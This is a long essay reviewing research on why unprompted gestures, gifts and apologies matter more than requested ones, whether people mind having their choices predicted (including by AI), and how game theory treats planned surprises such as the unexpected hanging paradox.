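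Liu, Rim and colleagues think that recipients pay more attention than senders do to the pleasant surprise of being contacted. In support of this, the gap between predicted and actual appreciation was larger when the contact came in a surprising context or from someone less close. So surprise probably explains some of the man's pleasure when his old friend rings. None of these experiments compared prompted with unprompted contact, so it is still unknown how much of his pleasure comes from the call being the friend's own idea.

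### When the recipient has made a list

The research on presents seems to favour requests strongly. *Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) reports five studies in which recipients appreciated requested gifts more than unrequested ones, while givers expected no difference. Stanford GSB's *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting* (2011) describes one study in which people made an Amazon wish list of ten products costing between $20 and $30. Some givers chose from the list, and others came up with their own gift at a similar price. Recipients preferred presents from the list and rated them more thoughtful and more personal. In another study, recipients appreciated money more than anything they had asked for.

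It is unclear how far to trust data from this source. In 2023, Harvard University placed Francesca Gino on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, over concerns about data tampering. *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, who had all worked with Gino, reports this and notes that she denies wrongdoing and sued the university. The paper on presents was not one of the four. Other researchers have relied on it heavily. Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015), for example, cite it as their evidence that recipients prefer gifts they specifically requested, so their review doesn't add a second test.

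The basic finding is still believable, since people usually know more about what they want than their guests do. But it concerns requests for a specific present when the occasion already called for one, as with wedding guests and husbands on birthdays. The studies varied who chose the present, so they provide little evidence about presents given without an occasion, or about whether the woman would have enjoyed her tulips more if she hadn't asked for them.

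Recipients may prefer their own choice partly because they have to live with it. *Why Certain Gifts Are Great to Give but Not to Get* (2016) argues that givers think mainly about the moment they hand over the present, while recipients think about how useful it will be once they own it. Recipients learn whatever a present reveals about the giver mostly at that moment, but they may own the present for years.

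Givers often care more about what a gift signals than about the gift itself. In five studies using gift registries, *Ask and You Shall (Not) Receive* (2016) found that close friends were more likely than distant ones to ignore the list and pick something that signalled the friendship, provided the recipient would know who it came from. If recipients prefer requested gifts, as Gino and Flynn describe, the closest friends bring some of the least welcome presents. They may think that buying from the list shows nothing about them, but the recipient may take it as a sign that they listened.

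One person can decide to give a gift and let the other choose it, as when a friend rings from a shop to ask what someone would like. Better still, the giver can work out what someone wants without being asked for it. A man who hears his sister complain in March about her blunt kitchen knives can buy her a good one in November, when she has forgotten mentioning it.

### Gestures as evidence of care

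A common explanation for the appeal of unprompted gestures is that they are evidence of care. A reminder can explain why a friend calls, but without a reminder or some other explanation, he most likely calls because he cares.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that an old friend still cares about him. In a given month, a friend who cares has a 30% chance of calling unprompted, and one who doesn't has a 3% chance. If the man asks for a call, a friend who cares agrees 90% of the time, and an indifferent one agrees 60% of the time, out of politeness. From these invented figures, he can work out what he should believe after each event. The last column starts from near-certainty instead.

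| What happens | New belief that he cares, starting from 50% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Friend calls unprompted | 91% | 99.9% |
| Friend doesn't call | 42% | 98.6% |
| Friend calls when asked | 60% | 99.3% |
| Friend refuses when asked | 20% | 96.1% |

An unprompted call is much better evidence of care than a requested one. But in most months no call comes, and the man learns little from the silence. He will probably learn slightly more on average by asking, because a refusal is so informative. His belief should move by about 15 percentage points if he asks and 13.5 if he waits. People may drop hints partly because asking directly carries a real risk of very bad news, while waiting leaves a small chance of very good news.

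The figures also show why some requested acts are better evidence of care than some unprompted ones. An act is strong evidence when an indifferent friend is much less likely to do it than a caring one. An indifferent friend might well forward a funny video without being asked, but he is unlikely to agree to drive someone to the airport at four in the morning.

Research on generosity supports this explanation. Jang, Chaudhry and Fishbach (2026), in *The Downside of Generosity*, found that people value a gift more if the giver gives to few others. They see such givers as less generous overall but more closely connected to each recipient. If a colleague brought cake for only one person, that person would probably take it as a sign of being liked. Cake for everyone would be weaker evidence of that, because the colleague might simply like baking. The cake is the same and unprompted in both cases,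 so the difference in its value comes from what it suggests about the relationship. The researchers also predicted that being one of only a few recipients would make people feel closer to the giver only if the giver had chosen them deliberately.

*Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness* describes an experiment by Tsang (2006) in which people felt more grateful when a helper seemed less selfish, but their sense of owing something changed little or not at all. This is a reason for caution about the older experiments, which often measured how much people did in return. People can repay a favour promptly because they are grateful or because they want to be rid of the debt.

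Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Steffel and colleagues report that recipients usually don't respond to how much thought or money went into a present. If presents mattered mainly as evidence of care, an afternoon spent choosing one should matter a lot. Recipients may never learn about that afternoon. Or people may exaggerate how much they use presents to judge their friends, and mostly notice whether they like the present.

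### Apologies that someone demanded

Apologies test this more directly, because the injured person can demand one. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* (2025) points out that apologies take little effort and are easy to fake, and that people find them more sincere when the offender also gives something up, such as by paying compensation. A demand should make an apology even weaker evidence of regret, because it gives the offender another reason to apologize.

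*Target and Observer Differences in the Acceptance of Questionable Apologies* (Risen and Gilovich, 2007) compared spontaneous apologies with coerced ones. Onlookers responded better to spontaneous apologies, as the explanation predicts, but recipients responded to both kinds alike. Risen and Gilovich attributed this partly to recipients' wish to seem forgiving and partly to habit, since most people reply to "sorry" with "that's all right" without thinking.

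When someone accepts an apology, that is weak evidence that it did them any good. *When Saying Sorry May Not Help* found a gap between what people show and what they feel. In one study, 426 people watched a video of a social rejection, with or without an apology. Those who saw the apology thought the rejected person would feel more pressure to express forgiveness (4.27 against 3.53), but didn't think the person was more likely to feel forgiving (3.42 against 3.40). A system that learned from the injured person's reply would treat the apology as having worked.

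Even children seem to notice that prompting is milder than coercion. In *Say You're Sorry* (2018), Smith, Anderson and Strausberger asked children aged four to nine about different kinds of apology. The children thought a willing apology worked about equally well whether or not an adult had prompted it, and the older ones thought a forced apology did less good. A parent who says "I think you hurt her feelings" may be pointing out something the child hadn't noticed, and the child can then be sorry about it.

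People sometimes want things other than sincerity from an apology. A man whom a newspaper has falsely called a thief wants it to admit the error in print, and he probably doesn't care whether the editor feels bad. Sincerity matters more when the injury was personal. *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of meetings between victims and offenders, says that an apology can restore a victim's sense of strength, but only if the victim sees it as sincere. Someone has arranged these meetings, so an apology there is never entirely the offender's own idea, and victims have to judge its sincerity by other signs.

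### If the recipient already knows

On the evidence account, a gesture should be worth less to someone who is already sure that the giver cares. In the last column of the table, a man who is 99% certain that his friend cares learns almost nothing from a call. Yet people who have been happily married for thirty years still like it when their spouse brings them tea.

*Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value* found part of the expected pattern. The experiment first had some strangers do a task designed to make them feel closer, then varied whether one of them apologised for a wrong. The apology did less to promote forgiveness when the victim already valued the relationship, partly because the closeness had already made the victim more forgiving. This is only indirect evidence about the cup of tea, because someone can value a relationship without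 being sure that the other person does.

Some of the remaining value still comes from evidence, but about something more specific than love itself. A wife who is certain that her husband loves her does not know whether he thought about her this afternoon, since he can love her and still often be inattentive. An unprompted gesture shows that he was paying attention. If a reminder on his phone had prompted the gesture, it would no longer show this, though she would be just as certain of his love.

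An unprompted gesture also has practical value, because it spares the other person the work of asking. Someone who has to ask for everything has to notice what needs doing, decide who should do it, and choose a good moment to bring it up. A wife is spared all of this if her husband sees that the car needs petrol and fills the tank. It would be nearly as good for her if an app reminded him, provided she didn't have to set it up. Couples who argue about housework may be arguing about this work even when they talk about love and thoughtfulness.

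An unprompted gesture may be worth more even apart from what it proves. A person who cares about a friend wants to do things for them, and the friend may value their doing so. This would explain why the man from the earlier example might feel cheated by a reminder he learned about only a year later, even if he never doubted his friend. It is hard to test, because a researcher would have to find people who were completely sure of a friend, then compare prompted and unprompted acts that had the same practical effects. I expect the difference to be small for most people and very important to a few.

 

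### Messages written with AI

Chatbots have made it easier to have the idea for a message without finding the words yourself. Liu, Kang and Wei (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, asked 208 adults to imagine that a close friend had sent them a thoughtful reply. Those who learned that the friend had used AI to improve the message thought the friend had made less effort, and they were less satisfied with the friendship. Help from another person had a similar effect, which suggests that people minded the friend handing over the work, not the use of AI in particular.

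In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than those from humans did, but that people felt less heard once they knew an AI had written them. The drop doesn't seem to come from the quality of the words.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the sympathetic replies to participants' accounts of emotional events, and the researchers labelled each reply as coming from a human or an AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as the evidence account predicts, since practical advice is useful whoever gives it.

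Some participants suspected, without any hint from the researchers, that the supposed human had used AI, and they found the reply less supportive. Such suspicion could become a problem for people who write their own messages. A careful letter of condolence used to be good evidence of care because an indifferent colleague was unlikely to spend an hour on one. If that colleague can now produce an equally good letter in a minute with AI, the letter is weaker evidence even when the sender did spend the hour. People may come to rely more on gestures that are still hard to delegate to AI, such as attending the funeral.

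These studies are about who wrote the words, but an assistant can also supply the idea. A man might remember the anniversary of his friend's father's death and ask a chatbot only for help phrasing a message. Or his assistant might remind him of the date, and he might then write three clumsy sentences himself. The friend would probably prefer to receive the clumsy sentences, but might be more moved to learn that the man had remembered the date without a reminder.

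## Do people mind having their choices predicted?

A woman who orders the same coffee every morning may be pleased when the barista starts making it as she walks in. She may be irritated if the café's app sends her the message "We know what you want". Both predictions are right, so if she minds only one, her reason must have to do with who made it, what they might do with it, or how they told her.

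Few experiments have directly tested whether people mind having their choices predicted. Researchers have more often put people in a competition, watched them while they decided, or offered them money that depended on a prediction.

### Competitors and partners

*Being Unpredictable Friend or Foe Matters* (Ybarra, Keller and colleagues, 2010) argues that whether people want to be predicted depends on whether they are competing or cooperating. In one experiment, people took part in a competition or a cooperative task and then drew the flight path of a moth, supposedly for a separate study. Those who had competed drew more variable, less predictable paths. In another, people who expected to compete with someone described themselves as harder to predict, less willing to open up and more willing to mislead.

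The moth task is a clever measure because drawing a wiggly line gives nobody an advantage over a rival. If competition did make people unpredictable in this task, the reaction is probably more of a reflex than a tactic. But people might also draw wiggly lines because they are more excited. The second experiment is easier to interpret, though it relied on self-reports.

A University of Michigan press release about this research, *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (2010), goes further, describing a natural aversion to being predicted and warning companies against showing customers their forecasts. The two experiments involved about 200 students, and neither involved shopping. Some of the examples in the release are also complaints about bad predictions. TiVo, an early digital video recorder, suggested neo-Nazi documentaries to a man who had watched *Gladiator*, and he would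 presumably have minded a better suggestion less.

People have good reason to care who is predicting them. Suppose a man will be in one of two cafés at noon, and someone looking for him guesses the right one 90% of the time. If that person is a friend, the accuracy helps them meet. If it is a debt collector, the man would do better to choose his café by tossing a coin, which would cut the collector's chance of finding him to 50%.

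*On Being Unpredictable and Winning* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between types of game. Unpredictability helps players in hide-and-seek and managers who inspect workers at random times. It has no clear advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

They then studied a contest in which an attacker and a defender each start with ten points and decide at the same time how many to spend. Both lose the points they spend. If the attacker spends more, he takes whatever the defender has left. Players who cared only about points would vary their spending but never spend more than six. An attacker who spends all ten can win at most ten, and only from a defender who spent nothing, so he could do as well by spending nothing himself.

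De Dreu and colleagues found that players' spending varied a lot from round to round, especially when attacking, which made their next moves harder to predict. But the researchers concluded that attackers were trying to win no matter how much they spent, rather than to earn as much as possible, and that both sides ended up poorer. So people sometimes make themselves unpredictable even when it doesn't earn them more money.

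Distrust seems to matter as well as competition. *Outgroup primes induce unpredictability tendencies under conditions of distrust* (2013) reports three experiments in which researchers reminded people of a group they did not belong to. In two of them, the reminder was of another racial group and too subtle to notice consciously. The reminders made people more unpredictable only if they tended to distrust others. Other researchers have often failed to replicate results from hidden reminders, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the third experiment, however, the researchers changed how distrustful people felt and found the same pattern.

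### Choosing something else

In the most direct test of whether people resist prediction, Rom Schrift, Klaus Wertenbroch, Quentin André and Douglas Frank measured people's preferences and then asked them to choose. People who believed that a computer program could predict their choices from those preferences picked options they liked less. The researchers presented the study at a symposium in Munich in 2017, and *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) summarises it.

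Two other groups did not do this. One group heard that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with their measured preferences, and they kept to their favourites. The other group heard about the prediction but ranked the options from best to worst instead of choosing one, and their rankings were honest.

André and colleagues don't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the result could come from a few stubborn people or from most of the group. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing AI Systems That Customers Won’t Hate* and INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash* also report the result, but they are accounts of the same experiment by overlapping groups of researchers and shouldn't count as further evidence.

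The researchers think people were reasserting their autonomy, meaning their sense that their choices are their own. MIT Sloan Management Review compares these people to the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who believes that people in a perfectly organised society would rebel just to prove they were not piano keys.

People may simply have taken the prediction as a dare. Someone who hears that a computer can predict them may enjoy proving it wrong, and they give up little by choosing their second-favourite biscuit. This would also explain why talk of consistency had no effect, since an unexpected choice defeats a prediction but only lowers a consistency score. The experiment would be better evidence of a serious objection if people had given up something they would miss.

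Because of this difference, INSEAD Knowledge advises companies to talk about customers' consistency and avoid calling them predictable. If that works, it suggests that people object more to being called predictable than to being predicted, since the company would know just as much about them either way.

### Being watched while deciding

A shop that wants to predict its customers has to collect information about them, and some people may dislike the collection more than the prediction. *On My Own* (Zwebner, Schrift and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies in which people disliked being observed before they had made up their minds.

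In one experiment, which Zwebner and Schrift describe in a summary of the research, students received a dollar to keep or spend at a table with ten baskets of products costing ten cents each. Someone secretly working for the researchers stood near the table and watched the student decide, stood with their back to the table, or waited by the experimenter and saw only what the student had picked. Students who were watched while they decided were more likely to buy nothing.

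In another study, students entered a raffle for a T-shirt. They could ask for a standard shirt with the university's logo or design their own, choosing the colour, logo, style and neckline. Students were more likely to ask for the standard shirt if they expected a research assistant to watch them design their own.

People also disliked a website more if it tracked how they reached a decision than if it tracked only the decision. They minded more if someone followed their deliberations live than if someone would watch a recording later. Zwebner and Schrift think that live observation makes people feel open to influence while they are still deciding, even if the observer never learns what they choose.

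Being watched is different from being predicted, although an observer might well guess what someone is about to pick. To avoid being watched, some students kept their money or took the standard shirt, which probably made them easier to predict. In the experiment with the computer program, people became harder to predict, so if both groups were protecting their autonomy, they did it in opposite ways.

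INSEAD Knowledge suggests that customers will accept a company tracking their purchases, but that the company should not track their searches or price comparisons. This might satisfy someone who dislikes being watched, but it would do much less for someone who dislikes being predicted, since a year of grocery receipts is often enough to forecast next week's shopping.

### Giving up a dollar to an AI

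In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied what people do when they think an AI has already predicted their choice. Their experiments used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to a wide audience in 1969.

In the original puzzle, a player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The closed box contains the million if the predictor forecast that the player would take only that box, and is empty if it forecast that the player would take both.

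There is a good argument for each choice. The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way the player gets $1,000 more by taking both. Philosophers call this causal reasoning, because it considers only what the choice can cause. The argument for taking only the closed box is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. This is evidential reasoning, in which a player treats their own choice as evidence of what the predictor has done.

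Naito and Shirado ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the version with real money, Box A always contained $1 and Box B contained $3 or nothing. Participants knew that Box B's contents depended on the AI's prediction and could no longer change.

| Choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In Study 1, 100 people played with an AI, which appeared on the screen as a robot whose eyes followed the cursor. Another 100 played with a picker wheel that filled Box B at random. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, giving up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% in the wheel group.

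Study 2, with 601 people, found a bigger difference. When a random device had filled the box, 15.3% gave up the dollar, compared with 45% when the AI had supposedly predicted their choice. A further group first had a short conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make people feel "understood" and "predicted", and to finish by telling them that it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no detectable difference, and 42% of that group gave up the dollar.

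Across the two studies, the AI raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39. Naito and Shirado calculate that this reduced average earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, compared with everyone taking both boxes. The lower figure applies if the AI predicts "only Box B" for everybody, so that people who leave Box A get $3 instead of $4. The higher figure applies if it predicts "both boxes" for everybody, so that people who leave Box A get nothing instead of $1.

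The AI did not predict anything, and the researchers told participants nothing about its accuracy. Participants still estimated, on average, that it would match their choice about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for the random device.

An accuracy of 62% is too low to justify giving up the dollar, even under evidential reasoning. Someone who held that belief could expect

Only Box B: 0.62 × $3 = $1.86

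Both boxes: $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

With these amounts, the AI would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time before taking only Box B paid better. In Nozick's version, accuracy just over 50% would be enough, because the possible prize is a thousand times the certain one. Some participants presumably put the AI's accuracy well above 62%. But people who took only Box B and people who took both gave similar estimates of its accuracy, so greater confidence in the AI doesn't seem to explain why some took only Box B.

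Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they tied what they would do to what they had expected themselves to do. In their comparison, a model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best, though only slightly better than a model of evidential reasoning alone. People who knew more about AI and people who liked taking risks were more likely to take only Box B. Participants' beliefs about free will and feelings about AI made no detectable difference.

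People's own explanations were more mixed. One participant said they would normally have taken the safe option, but committed to Box B because the AI was probably accurate. Others tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected. They thought it would see them as cautious and predict "both boxes", so they took only Box B. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they got nothing, though at least one of them was hoping for the $3. They may have wanted to defy the AI or misunderstood the rules.

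### Human experts and wrong predictions

Study 3 used imaginary situations instead of the boxes. In one, a job candidate has interviewed at a company that makes offers only to people it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company has made its decision but has not announced it when a second, equally attractive company invites the candidate to interview. Accepting the invitation can no longer affect the first company's decision, so declining the second interview is like leaving the dollar in Box A.

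The 303 participants made the choice equivalent to giving up the dollar in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when human experts had. So the effect also occurs with human predictors, and may be somewhat stronger with them.

In Study 4, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted "only Box B", and for the other half it always predicted "both boxes". In the second group, Box B was always empty, and the share of people who took only Box B gradually fell. It was still 30.6% in the last round, twice the share who had done so with a random device in Study 2.

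Naito and Shirado describe this as an effect that persisted through five wrong predictions in a row. But only people who took Box B alone every time got five wrong predictions, because the prediction was correct whenever someone took both boxes. Everyone had also seen only four results when they made their last choice. Still, nearly a third of people gave up a guaranteed dollar after several chances to learn that Box B was empty.

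As people in this group switched to taking both boxes, more of the AI's predictions came true. Across both groups, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though its predictions never changed. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI was learning to predict its users better.

These results show that people change their choices when they believe an AI has predicted them, but not that they dislike being predicted. Box B contained money only if the AI had predicted that the player would leave Box A, so even a player who didn't mind being predicted had a motive to go along with the prediction. Naito and Shirado also gave people no way to avoid it. To test whether people dislike being predicted, an experiment could have the AI make a prediction that didn't affect anyone's winnings, and let people pay a few cents to stop it.

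A few participants in Study 3 did object. One didn't want to work for a company that used AI to guess whether candidates were looking elsewhere. But this participant was objecting to how an employer treats people, and might have felt the same about a manager who checked candidates' diaries.

The results also differ from those of the experiment with the computer program, where people made the prediction less accurate by avoiding their favourites. In Study 4 people made the prediction more accurate, perhaps because it decided what was in Box B, which gave them a reason to work out what the AI had predicted and adjust to it. The program's prediction apparently had no consequences, so people could defy it and end up with only a slightly worse choice.

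### Wanting other people to be predictable

People often like others to be predictable, and will give up money for it. *Understanding Unpredictability* (Gerten, 2020) reports seven experiments in which 2,261 people compared a partner who behaved consistently with one who behaved inconsistently but might earn them more on average. The first three experiments were about colleagues at work, and the others used an economic game. In the last three, participants played a round for real money with the partner they had chosen.

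Gerten borrowed a measure from finance, the risk premium, which is the extra average return a gamble must offer before someone likes it as much as a guaranteed sum. The equivalent premium for an inconsistent partner was about 31%, so people would be as happy with a partner who reliably earned them $10 as with an inconsistent one who earned them $13.10 on average.

Part of this may be ordinary caution about money, since someone who can't predict their partner can't predict their own earnings. Even if people do value consistency in a partner for its own sake, they might not want to be consistent themselves, just as a poker player wants predictable opponents but doesn't want to be predictable.

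When people cooperate, though, the wish to predict others gives those others a reason to be predictable. If customers will pay extra for a plumber who turns up when he says he will, he gains by being that plumber. Drivers signal before turning left so that others can rely on what they will do, and few feel that this threatens their free will. People make promises and publish their opening hours for the same reason.

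Being predictable to a friend can also be pleasant in itself. A woman may feel that her husband hasn't been paying attention if he still can't guess, after twenty years, which film she would want to see. The results of Ybarra and colleagues partly fit this, since people who expected to cooperate were more willing to open up than people who expected to compete. But being willing to open up to someone isn't quite the same as wanting them to know what you will do next. The woman might value her husband's attention and care little about how accurate his predictions are.

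### Four possible reasons for minding

People may dislike being predicted because they fear that someone will exploit them, feel that their choices are no longer their own, want to keep something private, or dislike what the prediction implies about them. The circumstances in which they mind probably depend on the reason.

| Reason | When people should mind most | What should reassure them |
|---|---|---|
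| Fear of exploitation | The predictor gains at their expense | The predictor is on their side, or can't use the prediction |
| Autonomy | The prediction reaches them before they have decided | They can decide first |
| Privacy | The prediction reveals something they would rather hide | Nobody else can see it |
| Self-image | The prediction makes them seem dull, ordinary or bad | The prediction is flattering, or recognises how they want to change |

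The research on competition and distrust gives good support to fear of exploitation as an explanation, and the fear is often reasonable. A shop that knows a customer would pay £4 for biscuits has a reason to stop offering them at £2.50. The same customer could sensibly welcome a prediction used to help them find the biscuits and resent one used to set the price, because only the second use puts their interests in conflict with the shop's. This explanation works less well for the people who avoided their favourites, because nothing in André and colleagues' description suggests that anyone would use the prediction against them.

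Autonomy explains that result better, and also explains why people mind live observation more than a recording. But Schrift worked on both sets of experiments, so evidence from a separate group of researchers would be useful. People don't always want more control, either. André and colleagues describe interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died in intensive care. In France, doctors had decided whether to withdraw life support, while in the United States the parents had to decide. The French parents reported less distress, and most were grateful to the doctors, though some wished they had been more involved. Who makes a decision is a bigger matter than who predicts it, but the interviews are still evidence against the idea that people always resent losing some control.

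Privacy does not explain much in these experiments. The people who avoided their favourites had already told the researchers what they liked, and those who ranked the options continued to reveal their preferences. If privacy were the main worry about being watched, a permanent recording should bother people at least as much as a person looking on. Privacy probably matters more outside the laboratory. A woman who has not told her family that she is pregnant has an obvious reason to object if a chemist's app infers it and shows her prams, but she might not mind the app predicting her choice of toothpaste.

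Privacy and autonomy can also overlap. INSEAD Knowledge argues that deciding what to share is part of free will, so a person who loses control of their information loses some autonomy. Someone who complains that an app "knows too much" could be objecting to a loss of privacy or a loss of autonomy.

The evidence on self-image is indirect. The words "consistent" and "predictable" had different effects, perhaps because "consistent" sounds more like a compliment. INSEAD Knowledge also mentions research in which patients preferred a human doctor to a robot, even after hearing that the robot's diagnoses were more accurate, because they thought the robot would overlook what was unique about them. People who feel this way object to being treated as a typical case. A more detailed prediction might please them, but it would require more information about them.

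A correct prediction can be unwelcome to someone who is trying to change. André and colleagues give the example of a woman who is quitting smoking after a long history of buying cigarettes. A system that learns from her purchases will keep showing her cigarettes, and it may be right that she still wants them. But she also wants to stop wanting them, and the reminders make a relapse more likely.

These reasons call for different remedies, which is a problem for proposals to give people a right not to be predicted. The woman who is giving up smoking might welcome an app that predicted when she was most likely to relapse, if it used the prediction to help her get through the evening without smoking. A shopper who fears higher prices needs limits on what the shop can do with its forecast, and politer wording won't help. The woman with the café app might be satisfied if the app no longer messaged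 her before she had decided whether she wanted coffee.

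## Can someone plan a surprise for a person who expects it?

Suppose a woman's friends gave her a surprise party last year and would like to do it again. They need an evening when she won't expect it. She knows this, so she may try to guess which evening they will pick, and they may allow for her guesses. The best evening depends on which one she expects them to choose.

Economists study problems like this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Ordinary game theory can't describe what the friends want.

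### Why the outcome is not enough

In ordinary game theory, each player gives a number, or payoff, to every way the game can end. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, describe a man, Bob, for whom this doesn't work. He wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. If she is expecting a proposal, he would rather wait. His payoffs look like this:

| | Bob proposes | Bob waits |
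|---|---|---|
| Alice expects a proposal | 0 | 1 |
| Alice doesn't expect one | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary payoffs can't represent the fact that Bob should propose only when Alice doesn't expect it. They assign one number to "Bob proposes" and another to "Bob waits", so the higher number determines what he should do whether or not she expects a proposal. The woman's wish for a surprise party is also belief-dependent.

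Her friends can choose whether to hold a party, but they can't directly choose whether she expects it. If she can work out their plan, then adopting the plan changes how much it is worth. Counting "a party she expected" and "a party she didn't expect" as two different outcomes doesn't solve this, because which one they get depends on what she thought they would do.

A psychological game deals with this by letting payoffs depend on the players' beliefs as well as their actions. In the version Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1989, the only beliefs that could affect a player's payoff were that player's own, held before the game began. Battigalli and Dufwenberg removed both restrictions in *Dynamic psychological games* (2009). Both changes matter for surprises because the friends care about what someone else believes, and what she believes on Saturday depends on whether they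 held the party on Friday.

The method also covers people who want to do what others expect. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, a taxi passenger feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects, and each dollar of shortfall feels as bad as losing two dollars. If she thinks the driver expects $3, tipping $2 feels as bad as losing $4, because she pays $2 and feels guilty about the missing dollar. Tipping $3 costs her only $3, so she tips exactly what she thinks he expects.

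Bob's case is harder, because he wants to do the opposite of what Alice expects. If α is the probability that she gives to a proposal, his payoffs can be written as

Proposing: 1 − α

Waiting: α

If Alice thinks the chance is 50%, he gets 0.5 either way, so he may as well toss a coin. If he does, her estimate is correct. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that everyone's expectations are correct and nobody would gain by changing their plan.

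Bjorndahl and colleagues think people's beliefs are usually less fine-grained than exact probabilities. If Alice can only be sure or unsure that Bob will propose, tossing a coin no longer solves his problem. A 50% chance leaves her unsure, so Bob would do better to propose for certain. But if she knew that, she would be sure, and he would want to wait. So he has no plan, random or otherwise, that he would still want to follow once she knew it.

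### The executioner who cannot wait

In the best-known puzzle about planned surprises, a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged one morning next week and that the day will come as a surprise. The prisoner reasons that it can't be the last day, because by then he would be expecting it. With the last day ruled out, it can't be the day before either, and so on back to the first. He concludes that he won't be hanged, so he is surprised when the executioner comes on Wednesday.

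*The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* (Chow, 1999) calls the philosophical literature on this puzzle enormous, and most of it is about logic and knowledge. In one version, a teacher announces a surprise exam. *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics* (Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla, 2008) quotes the logician Raymond Smullyan's observation that the teacher can be right only if the students doubt her. Students who trust her completely will expect an exam on the last day if there hasn't been one yet, but students who have doubts can still be surprised.

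In *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, Geanakoplos (1996) asks on what day an executioner should come to surprise the prisoner as much as possible. He concludes that an executioner who can't commit in advance to a random schedule can't surprise the prisoner at all.

In a two-day version of the puzzle, the prisoner must be hanged on Monday or Tuesday morning. His surprise is 1 minus the probability he gave to being hanged that morning. If he is still alive on Tuesday, he knows he will be hanged that day, so his surprise is zero.

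First, suppose the executioner tosses a coin on Sunday and has to obey it. The prisoner knows about the coin but not how it landed. On Monday morning he thinks there is a 50% chance of hanging, so a Monday hanging has a surprise of 0.5. The expected surprise is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

A biased coin would do worse. If the chance of Monday is p, the expected surprise is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5.

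Now suppose nothing forces the executioner to obey the coin, and it came up Tuesday. On Monday morning, waiting would give him a surprise of zero, while hanging the prisoner now would give him 0.5, so he ignores the coin and hangs the prisoner on Monday. He would do the same if the prisoner thought Monday was 90% likely, because a surprise of 0.1 is still better than none. The prisoner can follow this reasoning, so he becomes certain of Monday, and the surprise falls to zero.

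The freedom to change his mind therefore lowers the executioner's payoff by 0.25. Geanakoplos compares this with Newcomb's problem, the two-box puzzle, where an extra tempting option also leaves the player worse off because it changes what the predictor expects.

The commitment helps only if the prisoner believes it. If he thinks the executioner will ignore the coin, he expects to die on Monday. If he survives Monday, he is certain he will die on Tuesday, so the execution cannot surprise him on either day. An executioner who wants to surprise him should therefore announce how he will choose the day and hide only the result.

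Commitment helps the executioner much more when there are more days to choose from. In the middle column below, the executioner commits to a day picked at random, with every day equally likely.

| Days available | Expected surprise with commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 365 | 0.98 | 0 |

The last column never changes because the two-day argument applies again each time a day is added. If the executioner waits on the first of three days, he is left with the two-day game, which is worth nothing to him. He therefore acts on the first day, and the prisoner expects it.

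Random plans have to include the last day, even though a hanging then surprises nobody. If Friday were impossible, a prisoner still alive on Thursday would be certain of being hanged that day. Sober (1998), in *To give a surprise exam, use game theory*, likewise advises the teacher never to give the last day a probability of zero. Equal chances aren't quite the best choice, though. Borwein (2005), in *Maximizing Surprise*, treats the puzzle as an optimisation problem. On the measure used here, the best plan for a five-day week gives Monday a 26% chance and Friday 16%, but it raises the expected surprise only from 0.54, the figure for equal chances, to 0.55.

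### When wrong guesses are costly

The prisoner loses nothing by expecting the executioner every morning, but students may have to stay up all night revising whenever they guess that an exam is coming. In one version of Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla's two-day exam game, students who wrongly guess that the exam is on the first day don't get a second guess. They would guess the first day if the teacher always chose it and wait for the second if she never did, so both sides have to be unpredictable. If each side cares equally about winning and losing, they should each toss a coin, and the students get a surprise exam one time in four.

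Unlike the executioner, this teacher doesn't need to commit herself, because she can benefit from waiting if the students waste their guess. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla say that surprise is also possible in a version where the exam must take place and a wrong guess on the first day carries no penalty. That doesn't follow from their own assumptions, because the students, like the prisoner, could safely guess "today" both times and never be surprised.

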